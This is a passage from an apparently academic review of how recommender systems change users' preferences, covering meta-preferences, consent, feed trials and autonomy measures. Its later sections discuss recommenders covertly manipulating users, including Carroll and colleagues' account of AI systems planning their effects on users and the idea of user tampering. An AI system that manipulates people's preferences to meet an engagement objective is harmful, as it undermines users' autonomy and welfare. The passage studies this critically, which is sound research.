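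Perhaps a hidden cause discredits a preference. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that sour grapes undermine autonomy because the influence is covert, so the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox in the fable could hardly go on disliking the grapes if he realised that he disliked them only because he couldn't reach them. By contrast, Colburn thinks that deliberately adjusting one's wants to fit one's possibilities can support autonomy. He doesn't object to every unconscious influence, since we rarely make ourselves hungry or sleepy on purpose.

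One way to apply this idea is to tell both users how their apps chose what to show them. The woman learns that fans of film scores often click on arias, and she will probably carry on listening. The man learns that his app kept choosing clips that made him reply in anger. If he then loses interest, his preference depended on his not knowing. But he may answer that the officials deserve to be shouted at, and a preference that survives disclosure can still be bad for someone, as smoking is for people who know about nicotine, which most smokers do.

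A new preference may also be flawed if the system narrowed the person's options. If the video app stopped showing ordinary local news while the man was still clicking on it, his taste may have changed partly because he could no longer get it. The same could be true of the woman if film scores gradually disappeared from her playlists. The companies could check their records for this, and could restore the old mix for a few weeks to see whether the old tastes returned. The results might count against the woman's new taste for opera and in favour of the man's new taste for outrage.

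Critics also object when someone else profits from a preference. Hildebrandt, in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, warns that recommenders may optimise for lucrative preferences and so help to produce the preferences they mine. Both apps profit from their users' new tastes, but an opera house that gives free concerts to attract subscribers also profits from the tastes it cultivates. Profit explains why a company cultivates one taste and not another, and it removes a reason to expect that the taste will be good for the user, but it doesn't show that the taste is bad.

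One test gives weight to a preference only if it came from reasoning. The woman's taste for opera would fail this test more clearly than the man's taste for outrage, because she heard arias until she liked them, without considering a single argument, whereas he has heard hundreds of arguments, most of them bad. Most people's tastes in food would fail too. The test is more useful for preferences that depend on beliefs, such as whom to vote for, because reasoning could have corrected the beliefs.

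None of these features reliably separates the two cases. Anyone who still thinks that opera was a gain and outrage a loss is probably judging opera and outrage themselves, or their effects on the rest of a person's life. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker would ignore where preferences came from when deciding which choices to respect. A ballot counts whatever led the voter to cast it that way, and he thinks a free society should treat other legitimate choices similarly. But elections do guard against some influences, since the secret ballot exists to protect voters from other people's pressure.

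### If tastes never change

Respecting people's choices doesn't tell us whether a change made them better off. Economists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that tastes are fixed. George Stigler and Gary Becker went furthest in a 1977 paper. As von Weizsäcker recounts, they proposed that everyone has the same unchanging preferences, so differences in behaviour must have other causes.

They explained changes in musical taste as the result of practice. A listener wants appreciation, and gets more of it from each hour as past listening builds up skill. Suppose an hour of opera gives the woman 1 unit of appreciation at first and 3 units after a year, while film scores always give her 2. After a year of practice she switches to opera, although she wanted appreciation all along. Her gain is 1 unit an hour, and we can measure it without choosing between her old tastes and her new ones.

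A harmful habit has the opposite effect. Suppose outrage clips give the man 3 units an hour at first and ordinary news gives him 2. After a year, the clips give him 1 and the news, which now seems dull, gives him 0.5. He still chooses the clips, but he is worse off than if he had never started watching them.

If Stigler and Becker were right, recommenders would never produce preferences, and the circularity argument would fail at its second step. But nobody can observe the units. The woman's listening history would look the same if her hours of opera had become less satisfying and her alternatives had declined even more. Their approach therefore replaces the dispute over which tastes to use with one about how people's hidden skills and habits affect their satisfaction.

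### Improvements that run in a circle

Von Weizsäcker asks whether we can still say that someone's situation has improved when their tastes have changed. He compares preferences to a measuring rod that changes length with the table it measures. Such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed.

He starts with a series of steps. At each step, a person moves to something they prefer, judged by the tastes their present situation has given them. Their tastes then adjust to the new situation, and they may move again. Such a series can bring them back to where they started. Suppose Ines can have one of three feeds, and her ranking of them depends on which one she is used to.

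| Feed she is used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Running | Cooking | Gossip |
| Running | Gossip | Running | Cooking |
| Gossip | Cooking | Gossip | Running |

A user's interests shift from cooking to running, then to gossip, and then back to cooking. She welcomes each change, and the company could report three improvements in a row, but she ends up where she began. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel illustrate this by quoting a childhood fantasy in which the land changes shape as you walk, so that you can reach any place without going uphill.

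To rule out circles, von Weizsäcker relies on a condition he calls adaptive preferences, a term he uses differently from Elster. If someone accustomed to x prefers y to x, they must still prefer y once they are accustomed to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would like to live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there.

Ines's rankings meet this condition at every step, so the condition isn't enough by itself. Von Weizsäcker proved that a series of improvements can't lead back to its starting point if we add assumptions that suit goods people can have in any quantity. Very small changes in goods or tastes can't reverse a clear preference, and more of any good must be better. If we draw a curve through all the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally, the curves for different tastes may cross only once. With more than two goods, any improvement reached by a detour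 must also be reachable through a mixture of its start and end points. Ines could only swap one whole feed for another, so no mixture was available to her.

A simpler proof uses a stronger assumption, that people enjoy any situation most once they are used to it. Suppose Ines's cooking feed is worth 5 to her. She moves to a feed worth 6 by her present tastes, and its value rises to 7 once she is used to it. Her next move must be to something worth more than 7. Because the value rises with each move, she can't return to the cooking feed.

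Von Weizsäcker also proved a result in the other direction. Suppose that there are no circles, and that what a person buys at given prices eventually settles at the same point whatever tastes they started with. Then a fixed scale V exists such that a series of improvements can lead from x to y exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). An economist could use V much as earlier economists used fixed tastes.

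This is an impressive answer to the problem of the changing rod, but it may count too many things as improvements. The dependent user's month was at first worth $105 with the app and $100 without it, and a year later $80 and $30. The user preferred the app before getting used to it and prefers it even more afterwards, so it meets von Weizsäcker's condition and counts as an improvement, although the value of the user's month fell from $100 to $80. The simpler proof doesn't cover this case, because the user enjoys the app less once used to it.

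Von Weizsäcker's other assumptions also fit recommenders badly. More video isn't always better for someone with an hour to spare. Tastes may also settle in different places depending on where they started, as Bob's do if his app always shows him conspiracy videos when he prefers them and none when he doesn't. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that in such cases a person may end up with something better than its close alternatives but worse than a more distant one.

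### When everything else changes too

Another approach is to check a new preference against the rest of a person's attitudes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) explains when this does and doesn't work. Simon always takes cake in the cafeteria at work, but regrets it whenever he is training for a marathon. His preference for fruit fits better with his regret and his ambition to run well, so we have reason to trust it. The check works because moving the cakes to another shelf wouldn't change his ambition.

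A larger change could alter the attitudes we would use to judge it. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Residents protested, but most of them approved once the city had carried out the plan. They may have learned that their fears were wrong. But the change may also have altered how much they liked being outdoors and how much they minded a slower journey, and we would use those attitudes to check their approval. A single recommended video is a small change, like moving the cakes in a cafeteria, but years of daily recommendations may affect people's attitudes more as closing the city centre did.

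For such cases, the article proposes treating a person's preferences as a range. We discard any that rest on false beliefs. The remaining preferences set upper and lower limits on what we may say about the person's welfare, and we use other evidence to choose within those limits. Suppose an energy-saving appliance has an even chance of saving someone €1,500 or costing them €1,000. It is worth €250 to them if they weigh losses and gains equally, but −€250 if they count losses double. Their preferences don't settle whether a government should require the appliance, so the government could reasonably decide based on the results of a trial.

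This method can treat Bob and Diana differently, although their scores are the same. The converted Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy videos rests on false beliefs, so we discard it, and only his original dislike remains. Neither the tired nor the energised Diana is mistaken about her trainer's nudges, so we can use evidence about her health to decide in favour of the nudges.

The limits are meant to prevent paternalism by barring anyone from claiming that something benefits a person more than that person would say it does under any acceptable conditions. But a recommender can move the limits. Before the woman heard any opera, a year of it might have been worth between 0 and 1 to her. If the app makes her love it, the upper limit may rise to 8. A company that can create enthusiasm can therefore widen the range of claims it is allowed to make about its own product, unless we also discard some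 preferences because of how they arose. To do that, we would need a test of origins, which is hard to find, as the opera and outrage examples showed.

### Standards that don't depend on present wants

One alternative is to ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Economists sometimes write this as

V(x) = U(x, f) − b(x, f),

where U is how much someone values x in situation f, b is the effect of their mistakes, and V is what remains. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) discusses how plausible such "purified" preferences are. Some critics reject the idea that each of us contains a rational agent whose preferences our psychology distorts. Informed preferences deal well with Bob, who believes falsehoods. They help less with the heavy metal fan, who has the same problem as Paul's prospective parents, because he can't know what loving fado is like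 until his tastes have changed.

Another alternative is that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If someone lost all desire for friends but nothing else changed, their friends would presumably still be good for them. This standard can explain why it might be a loss to stop caring about local news, even for someone who doesn't miss it. But someone has to decide what goes on the list of goods, and most lists are too general to settle ordinary cases. Opera offers beauty and may offer knowledge, but the man watching council meetings can also say that he is learning how his town works.

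Sen and Nussbaum favour judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. The outrage viewer might still be able to sleep, read a long article and talk calmly to a neighbour who votes differently. By this standard, he has lost little if he can do all this and prefers his videos, but something important if he no longer can, however content he is. Researchers could test some of these abilities directly, for example by checking whether people can still follow a 40-minute documentary. But an unused capability counts as much as one used every day, so judging by capabilities may miss the change in a person who could go to a council meeting but no longer cares to.

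Robert Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to choose, without asking whether people's preferences are stable or sensible. For recommenders, this might mean letting users choose between several algorithms. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) studies whether such a choice improves consumers' welfare. The experiment first measured people's preferences, then had them choose with the help of personalised recommendations. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options with higher expected value. Measuring preferences first gives the researcher a standard that the experiment's own recommendations couldn't have shaped.

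Thoma (2020) replies that Sugden's criticisms of other economists don't give enough reason to adopt his more radical proposal. Opportunity is also a weak standard for a service that already offers more videos than anyone could watch. X offers a chronological feed, yet about three-quarters of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the default algorithm. By Sugden's standard, the option made X better whether or not anyone used it, but the tastes of people who didn't use it could change just as much as if it weren't there.

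### The charge of paternalism

All these standards except opportunity allow someone to conclude that a user is worse off when the user says otherwise. Many economists regard that as disrespectful. Thoma describes their starting point as deference to each person's own view of what is good for them, which economists should override only in limited cases. Their caution has some basis, since people with power have often been wrong about what was good for others.

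Deferring to users does not make a recommender neutral, though, because it has to put something at the top of the feed, and that choice may affect the views it defers to. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about letting users vote on how a system should work. No method of combining people's values is free of values, since someone must decide what goes to the vote. A company that uses clicks to decide what to show has also implicitly made a judgement about what is good for its users.

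The charge has more force against what a company might do with its conclusions. Suppose the video company decides that the outrage viewer is worse off. It could stop recommending the clips but leave them easy to find, which would end a promotion he never asked for. Or it could keep recommending string quartets until he preferred them, then cite his new contentment as evidence that it was right.

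## Can people's wishes about their own preferences settle the matter?

Suppose the man had told the company that he was tired of enjoying outrage and wished he liked string quartets instead. By changing his tastes, the company would then be helping him become the person he wanted to be, and it would be hard to call that paternalism.

Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Wanting to watch people shout at officials is a first-order desire. Wishing not to want that is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. In his example, a doctor who treats drug addicts would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug.

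Frankfurt also compared three addicts. One hates his craving and fights it without success, one is glad to have it, and one, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. All three take the drug, so we can't distinguish them by what they do. Similarly, we can't determine from a recommender's log of clicks how users feel about the desires they act on. Researchers who study recommenders call second-order desires meta-preferences.

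### Four attitudes to a taste

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that we can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones only by learning what people want to want. They distinguish four attitudes, and the table adds examples.

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel that way | Righteous pleasure: a man loves the fado on his playlist and is glad he does | Righteous hatred: a woman can't stand the shouting clips in her feed and is glad she can't |
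| Wishes to feel otherwise | Guilty pleasure: a student enjoys the celebrity gossip in her feed and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: a man finds the documentaries his app suggests dull and wishes he enjoyed them |

Suppose Ines had always wished she enjoyed running, and her liking for it rises from 0.2 to 0.8. She has moved from guilty hatred to righteous pleasure. Suppose the student's liking for gossip also rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but she had been glad to find it dull and wishes she still did. She has moved from righteous hatred to guilty pleasure. The two changes are equal by a measure of distance, but the women's meta-preferences show that only Ines wanted hers.

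Bob's case is harder to classify because his meta-preference changed along with his preference. At first he disliked conspiracy videos and approved of disliking them, but later he liked them and approved of that. Whether he approves of the change therefore depends on when we ask him.

"Righteous" here means only that the person approves of their own preference. A man who enjoys racist jokes and is proud of it would have a righteous pleasure, so the table can be used to separate tastes people want to have from tastes they don't, but not to identify which are harmful.

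Ashton and Franklin add that wishing one didn't have a taste now is different from wanting to lose it in future. They call wishes about future tastes conative preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to start enjoying them, because so many dishes contain them. A recipe app that never suggested mushrooms would leave this person with a dislike they don't want. Keeping someone's preferences fixed can therefore go against their wishes as much as changing them can.

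Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong preference. If the student loves gossip and only faintly wishes she didn't, an app that removed all of it would probably serve her badly.

### When the result is welcome and the means are not

Suppose Ines learns how her app made her a runner. For three months it held back her friends' cooking posts, and late at night it showed her running videos right after clips that made her feel unfit. She is delighted to love running and furious with the app. She has a meta-preference for the new taste, but she also has a preference about how her tastes change, which Franklin and colleagues call a preference-change preference.

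Ashton and Franklin say that people generally welcome self-development, in which they choose to change by gaining knowledge or experience. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission. In their view it need not be secret, so Ines could have known exactly what the app was doing and still have been manipulated.

Conversely, a man might agree to try a gossip feed for a week, after getting a full explanation of how it works, and then be unable to get rid of a taste for gossip that he doesn't want.

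Franklin and colleagues also use meta-preferences to question the standard of what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. Anyone who applies that standard assumes that people want calm reflection to determine who they are, but some people feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives.

### Asking the right question

Companies already survey their users, but rarely about what preferences they want to have. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video they just watched matches their interests. Meta trains a small model on the answers and uses its predictions to adjust the ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via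 Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that watch time and questionnaire scores both rose in a week-long test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic.

The student with the guilty pleasure should give every gossip video a 5 on Meta's survey, because each one matches her interests perfectly. She can't use the survey to report that she wishes they didn't interest her.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* came closer to measuring such wishes. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They built one recommender from the actual preferences and another from the ideal ones, then tested both on new participants, who each received one article. When the two recommenders disagreed, the ideal one was more likely to suggest articles such as personal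 finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to suggest articles such as a paternity scandal. People chose the ideal recommendation less often (40% against 52%), but after reading it they rated their time as better spent (4.26 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale).

One article can't show whether a year of such recommendations would bring people's wants closer to their ideals. People may also name ideals because they sound respectable. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* tried to reduce this problem by having 20 young adults build a feed for an invented person. But someone may want a more worthwhile feed for a stranger than for themselves.

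Buttons in the feed also give some evidence of what people wish they wanted. After Facebook introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" in 2022, Meta noted that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. These posts could be guilty pleasures, or people could be liking a cousin's post out of politeness.

To judge a shift in preferences, a researcher needs wishes recorded at different dates. In March, Ines's app could ask what she would like to enjoy more or less by the summer. In June, it could offer her a fixed set of videos, see which she enjoyed, and ask again what she wished, without showing her the March answer. If she wanted to enjoy running more, now does, and is still glad, the shift fits both her March and her June wishes. If she wanted to avoid that shift in March but is glad of it in June, her case is like Bob's, and the researcher could at least see this from the record.

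### Consent before the change

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content but not about its effect on them. The recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about their tastes. If it infers that someone likes 1970s musicals, and they reply that this doesn't match their broader preferences, it could treat what they watched as an anomaly.

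Asking users about one video at a time would be pointless if tastes change slowly. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, with the step size used earlier, a user's interest takes about 160 showings to rise from 1 to 2. No single showing changes it enough to justify a warning, so the app would have to ask about the cumulative effect: "If you keep watching these, you may come to prefer them to cooking. Is that all right?"

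It would also have to predict well, and the network that Carroll and colleagues trained did not always do so, even in a simulated world. The heavy metal fan couldn't have given fully informed consent to loving fado, but he could have consented to the means by which his taste changed. "Play me things I've never heard, and I don't mind where it leads" is a preference-change preference, and he could have expressed it without foreseeing the result.

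### Trials of feeds built on stated wishes

Several groups have built feeds based on what people say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a survey of people's values to reorder posts from their own feeds on X, then asked them which of two feeds contained more content reflecting a given value. This tests whether the ranking matches what people said they wanted, but not whether it makes them better off.

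Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 400 people and posts from Bluesky, reported in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. An AI system then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post to leave out. The others received written advice and revised their descriptions themselves. Each person compared the resulting feed with one built from their first description.

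| Compared with the feed from their first description | After the interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview helped people notice what they had left out. One person had asked for news of "my community" without saying where it was, and specified north-east Ohio when interviewed. Some people who disliked the interview-based feed found it repetitive, because a very specific request can rule out most of the available posts.

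The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed based on their first description, which they had written before the interview. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them think harder about what they wanted to see. The ratings therefore reflected wishes that the interview had helped to form. Those wishes may be an improvement, but they make the earlier ones harder to recover.

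*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) followed people for longer. Fifteen participants used YouTube Shorts on a computer for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. All of them could write down what they wished to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, a browser extension also asked about these wishes during viewing, suggested new ones, and kept adjusting the feed. It adjusted the feed partly by inserting and removing videos and partly by imitating someone who liked what the participant wished to see, so that YouTube's own recommender would respond. The other seven had to remember to update their wishes and start the adjustment themselves.

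In the group with prompts, 49.3% of videos matched something people had asked to see more of, and these videos took up 58.7% of viewing time. In the other group, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. People with prompts also felt more in control. They gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the trial was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much unwanted material they saw, which is the result that matters most for someone trying to escape a guilty pleasure.

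Most of the wishes were about topics, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York. People seldom mentioned compulsive use or the pace of their feeds. Someone who asks for more Beatles history probably likes it already, so the trial was a better test of whether a feed can follow stated preferences than of whether it can help people acquire the preferences they want.

### What heavy users prefer

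A survey of Americans shows how hard it is to use such wishes as a standard. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, people preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social*, an Italian news report from August 2026 on what appears to be the same survey, took the figures to suggest that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

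Algorithmic feeds may have changed people's wishes about their own preferences. It is also possible that nobody's wishes changed, and that people who already liked the feeds spend more time on them. A survey taken at one time would give the same results in both cases.

Age could also produce the pattern. In January 2025, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In the younger group, 43% normally spent five or more hours a day on social media, compared with 13% in the older group. These figures imply that under-30s made up about 22% of adults but nearly half of these heavy users. If preferences depended only on age group, heavy users would have preferred chronological feeds by about 44% to 33%, compared with 51% to 24% among all adults.

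So the lead for chronological feeds would have fallen by 16 points even if use had no effect on anyone's wishes. In the newer survey it fell by 26 points, from a lead of 20 to a deficit of 6. The comparison is rough because the surveys may define heavy use differently, but age could explain much of the gap.

Even if using an algorithmic feed did change what people wanted, the change might be for the better. Heavy users know more about what the feed is like, and some may have dropped a prejudice against it. To find out whether use has any effect, researchers could randomly assign people to a feed, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, and ask afterwards which feed they would choose for the coming year. That would show which feed people wanted, but researchers would need a separate question to learn which tastes people wanted the feed to give them.

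### If the wish can change too

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preference itself. If it first persuaded the student that gossip was a healthy interest in other people, she would then approve of however much gossip it showed her. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant across the street may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas changing that wish might take something like a chronic illness. The example is persuasive for lunch, but for the general claim they cite only Pettigrew's philosophical book *Choosing for Changing Selves* and report no measurements of stability.

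People's wishes about their own preferences may last a few hours but not five years of daily recommendations, and critics of recommenders worry most about slow change. Popowski and colleagues' interviews appear to have changed people's standards in one sitting, although those were standards for posts, not deep commitments. A better test would record people's actual and ideal preferences, give them different feeds for a year, and compare how much each kind of preference had changed.

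A company could protect itself from the charge of manipulation by following the wishes people recorded when they joined, but a user who signed up at 16 wishing to be cool might then be stuck with that wish at 25. This is the same problem Derek has with his poetry, except that it concerns meta-preferences, so asking about them doesn't remove the choice between earlier and later selves.

### People with no wish, and wishes about wishes

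Many people have never considered which tastes they would like to have. Even on the simpler question of how a platform should order posts, about a fifth of Americans in YouGov's 2025 survey chose none of the three methods offered. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* asked people to rate each method separately, and 76% called chronological feeds good while 48% called algorithmic ones good, so many people must have been content with either. Asking such people to choose may create a preference they did not have before.

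A defender of Ashton and Franklin could answer that general wishes cover many particular cases. Someone who has no view about fado may still want to discover new music or to avoid becoming angrier. This helps, but the company would decide how to interpret such wishes, and it would have a lot of leeway.

Other people have several wishes about their preferences, and these can conflict. The student enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't, but she also wants to be rid of that wish because she suspects it is only snobbery. She could then distrust that suspicion too. Frankfurt thought that people can end such a series by committing decisively to one desire, after which no question remains about the higher levels. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority over the rest.

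Few people form preferences beyond a third level, so the endless series is less of a worry than Watson's question about authority. Franklin and colleagues partly answer that question by weighing preferences and meta-preferences against each other instead of always following the meta-preference, but they don't say how to set the weights.

### Controls that people forget

A recommender can follow only the wishes it receives. In Barua and colleagues' trial, the seven participants who received no prompts made only one refinement to their wishes in total over ten days. One participant forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a consultancy's finding that 94% of regular users have taken action to manage what their feeds show them. These findings can both be true, because the 94% would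 include someone who had muted a single account once.

Low use is partly due to design. Participants in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds that people specify themselves, wanted to adjust the feed while using it instead of leaving it to change settings. Participants in *PILOT* (2025), a similar project on Bluesky, used quick reactions to steer the feed while browsing and written rules when they wanted to be more deliberate. Once Barua and colleagues put the questions into the feed, people made an average of 11.5 refinements each, most without leaving it.

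Prompts bring back the problem of influence, however, because someone has to decide what to ask and when. After the student has spent an hour on gossip, an app could ask whether she wants to see less of it or whether she would like to follow three more celebrities, and she might sincerely say yes to either question.

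## Can a loss of autonomy be measured?

If the student agrees to follow three more celebrities because her app prompted her at a weak moment, she may enjoy following them and still have grounds for complaint, since the company chose both the prompt and its timing. Her complaint would be about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives.

Critics treat a loss of autonomy as a separate harm because a company can steer people towards something good and still wrong them. Suppose a video app secretly makes its feed duller after midnight, and a man who would have stayed up until two goes to bed instead. He sleeps well and his welfare improves, but the company made a decision that was his to make.

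*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists reasons why influence may be unethical. One is that it reduces a person's agency, which some philosophers consider degrading even when the person ends up better off. Others reply that agency is valuable mostly as a means to other things, and that people happily give some of it up when they follow a recipe. If the man had asked for a dull feed at midnight, he would have had no complaint, even though the feed and the benefit would have been the same. A measure of autonomy therefore has to include more than what the app showed and how things turned out.

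### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers developed most accounts of manipulation for cases in which one person manipulates another, so a recommender is harder to judge. Suppose nobody at the company wanted the man's app to lead him from local news to clips of people shouting at officials. The engineers trained the system to increase viewing time, and because he spent longer watching clips that made him angry, it came to recommend more of them.

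Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On a strict reading, the company did not manipulate him, because nobody meant to exploit his anger. If we drop the requirement of intent, we still have to say what was hidden. He may know that the app is designed to keep him watching but not that it does so by making him angry, which the engineers may not know either. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish secrecy of intent, where people don't know the aim of the influence, from secrecy of means, where they don't know how it works.

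On other accounts, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A clip can do this without anyone intending it, by holding the man's attention before he has considered whether to watch. But an aria can do the same to the woman who came to love opera. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking also influence people without telling them anything new, and it is far from obvious that these are manipulative.

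Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, thinks that indifference makes influence manipulative. On his account, manipulators want a certain effect and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it to the other person. Marcia Baron similarly argues that people can manipulate without knowing it, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. These accounts fit the case best, because a company that trains for viewing time and never asks why people watch is indifferent in this sense. But the music company was just as indifferent to the woman's reasons for liking opera. Either most training for engagement is manipulative, even when everyone is glad of the result, or indifference alone doesn't make influence manipulative.

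The system itself may also have something like intent. Carroll and colleagues say that it does if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They add that this implies nothing about its moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. Researchers could test for such planning by changing the effects of actions in a simulated world and seeing whether the system adapts. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering makes a similar comparison. Without any intent requirement, a single random recommendation made to explore a user's tastes could count as manipulation if it happened to do covert harm.

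### Which preferences are a person's own?

Accounts of autonomous preference concern the person who changed, so they apply whether or not anyone intended the change. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. He also required that the process not prevent them from reflecting on it, and that their reflection be minimally rational.

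The fado lover probably passes this test, because he would have let his playlist keep drifting towards fado if he had noticed it. Ines fails it in the version of her story where the app held back her friends' cooking posts and made her feel unfit. She loves running, but she would have resisted what the app did. Christman's account can therefore explain how someone endorses a taste and still has a complaint about how they acquired it. The account is hard to apply because it often depends on a reaction that never took place, and if we ask Ines about it now, the process has already changed her.

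Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes two parts of authenticity. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. The other is self-understanding, which people need to work out which desires to endorse. Brown argues that today's recommenders damage volitional alignment, because clicks reveal little about second-order desires, but can help with self-understanding.

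The journalist Ellie House, for example, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. This could have happened without either company intending it. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative Muslim and starts to limit contact with her relatives. But the app may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood, in which case she has learned something false about herself.

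Brown recommends giving users more control and explaining why the system treats two users as similar. But control can limit discovery. If House had specified everything in her feeds, she might never have seen the playlist. Brown proposes that the app tell users whose tastes theirs resemble and ask whether they want more of the same. Even so, a change to a recommender could improve one part of authenticity and damage the other, and a single score would not show this.

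### How long does it take to leave a category?

In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed one of the first measures of how freely people can change their tastes. They designed the measure, Barrier-to-Exit, to approximate the effort a user must make before the system recognises that their preference has changed.

The calculation starts with a user's recorded interest in a category during a period,

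c = Σ mⱼrⱼ,

where rⱼ is the user's rating of item j and mⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how well the item fits the category. A reader who gives four stars to a pure thriller and two stars to a book that is half thriller has an interest in thrillers of 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

An upper threshold X and a lower threshold Y mark the limits of the user's usual interest. For each category, they lie two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average, and Rakova and Chowdhury then average them over all categories. When interest has been above X and later falls below Y, the user counts as having left the category. The barrier is the sum of the interest recorded in between:

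Barrier-to-Exit = Σ c_τ, for the periods τ in which Y < c_τ < X.

The table gives invented examples, with the thresholds fixed at 10 and 2 for simplicity.

| Reader | Interest in thrillers, month by month | Barrier-to-Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves slowly | 12, 8, 6, 3, 1 | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 |
| Leaves quickly | 12, 5, 1 | 5 |
| Leaves at once | 12, 1 | No score |
| Never leaves | 12, 8, 8, 8, 8 | No score |

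The last row shows that the measure would leave out the worst cases, because a reader whom the recommender had trapped completely would never fall below the lower threshold. The first row is ambiguous because the reader may have lost interest gradually without any resistance from the system. The formula uses only the reader's ratings, not what the system recommended. It also treats dislike as interest, since ten one-star reviews of thrillers add up to 10 and a single five-star review to only 5.

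Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the measure on one user of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university. They could not include the site's recommendations, which were not public. They acknowledge that a full analysis would require counterfactual worlds. They also suggest showing users the scores so they could monitor the system and adjust the thresholds themselves.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon's book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The full dataset had about 51 million ratings, but only about 50,000 people had rated enough books and changed enough to have a score. Adjusted for how many books people rated, and for differences between readers and between categories, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years.

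Rystrøm concludes that it became harder for these readers to change their preferences, but says the study found no "smoking gun" for manipulation. The readers were unusually active, there were few observations from the early years, and Amazon's recommendations probably depended more on browsing and purchases than on ratings. There was also no comparison group, so the barrier could have risen because the catalogue grew, or because reviewers in 2018 were slower to abandon a genre than those in 1998. The study shows a trend in how people rated books, and the recommender is one possible cause.

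### What if the user had acted differently?

Other researchers test the recommender directly by changing its input. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which the auditor decides which changes to allow in a user's history or in other people's data, runs the recommender on the changed data, and calculates a score from how the next recommendation differs. The auditor doesn't need to understand the system's code but must be able to run the system on altered data, which outsiders can rarely do.

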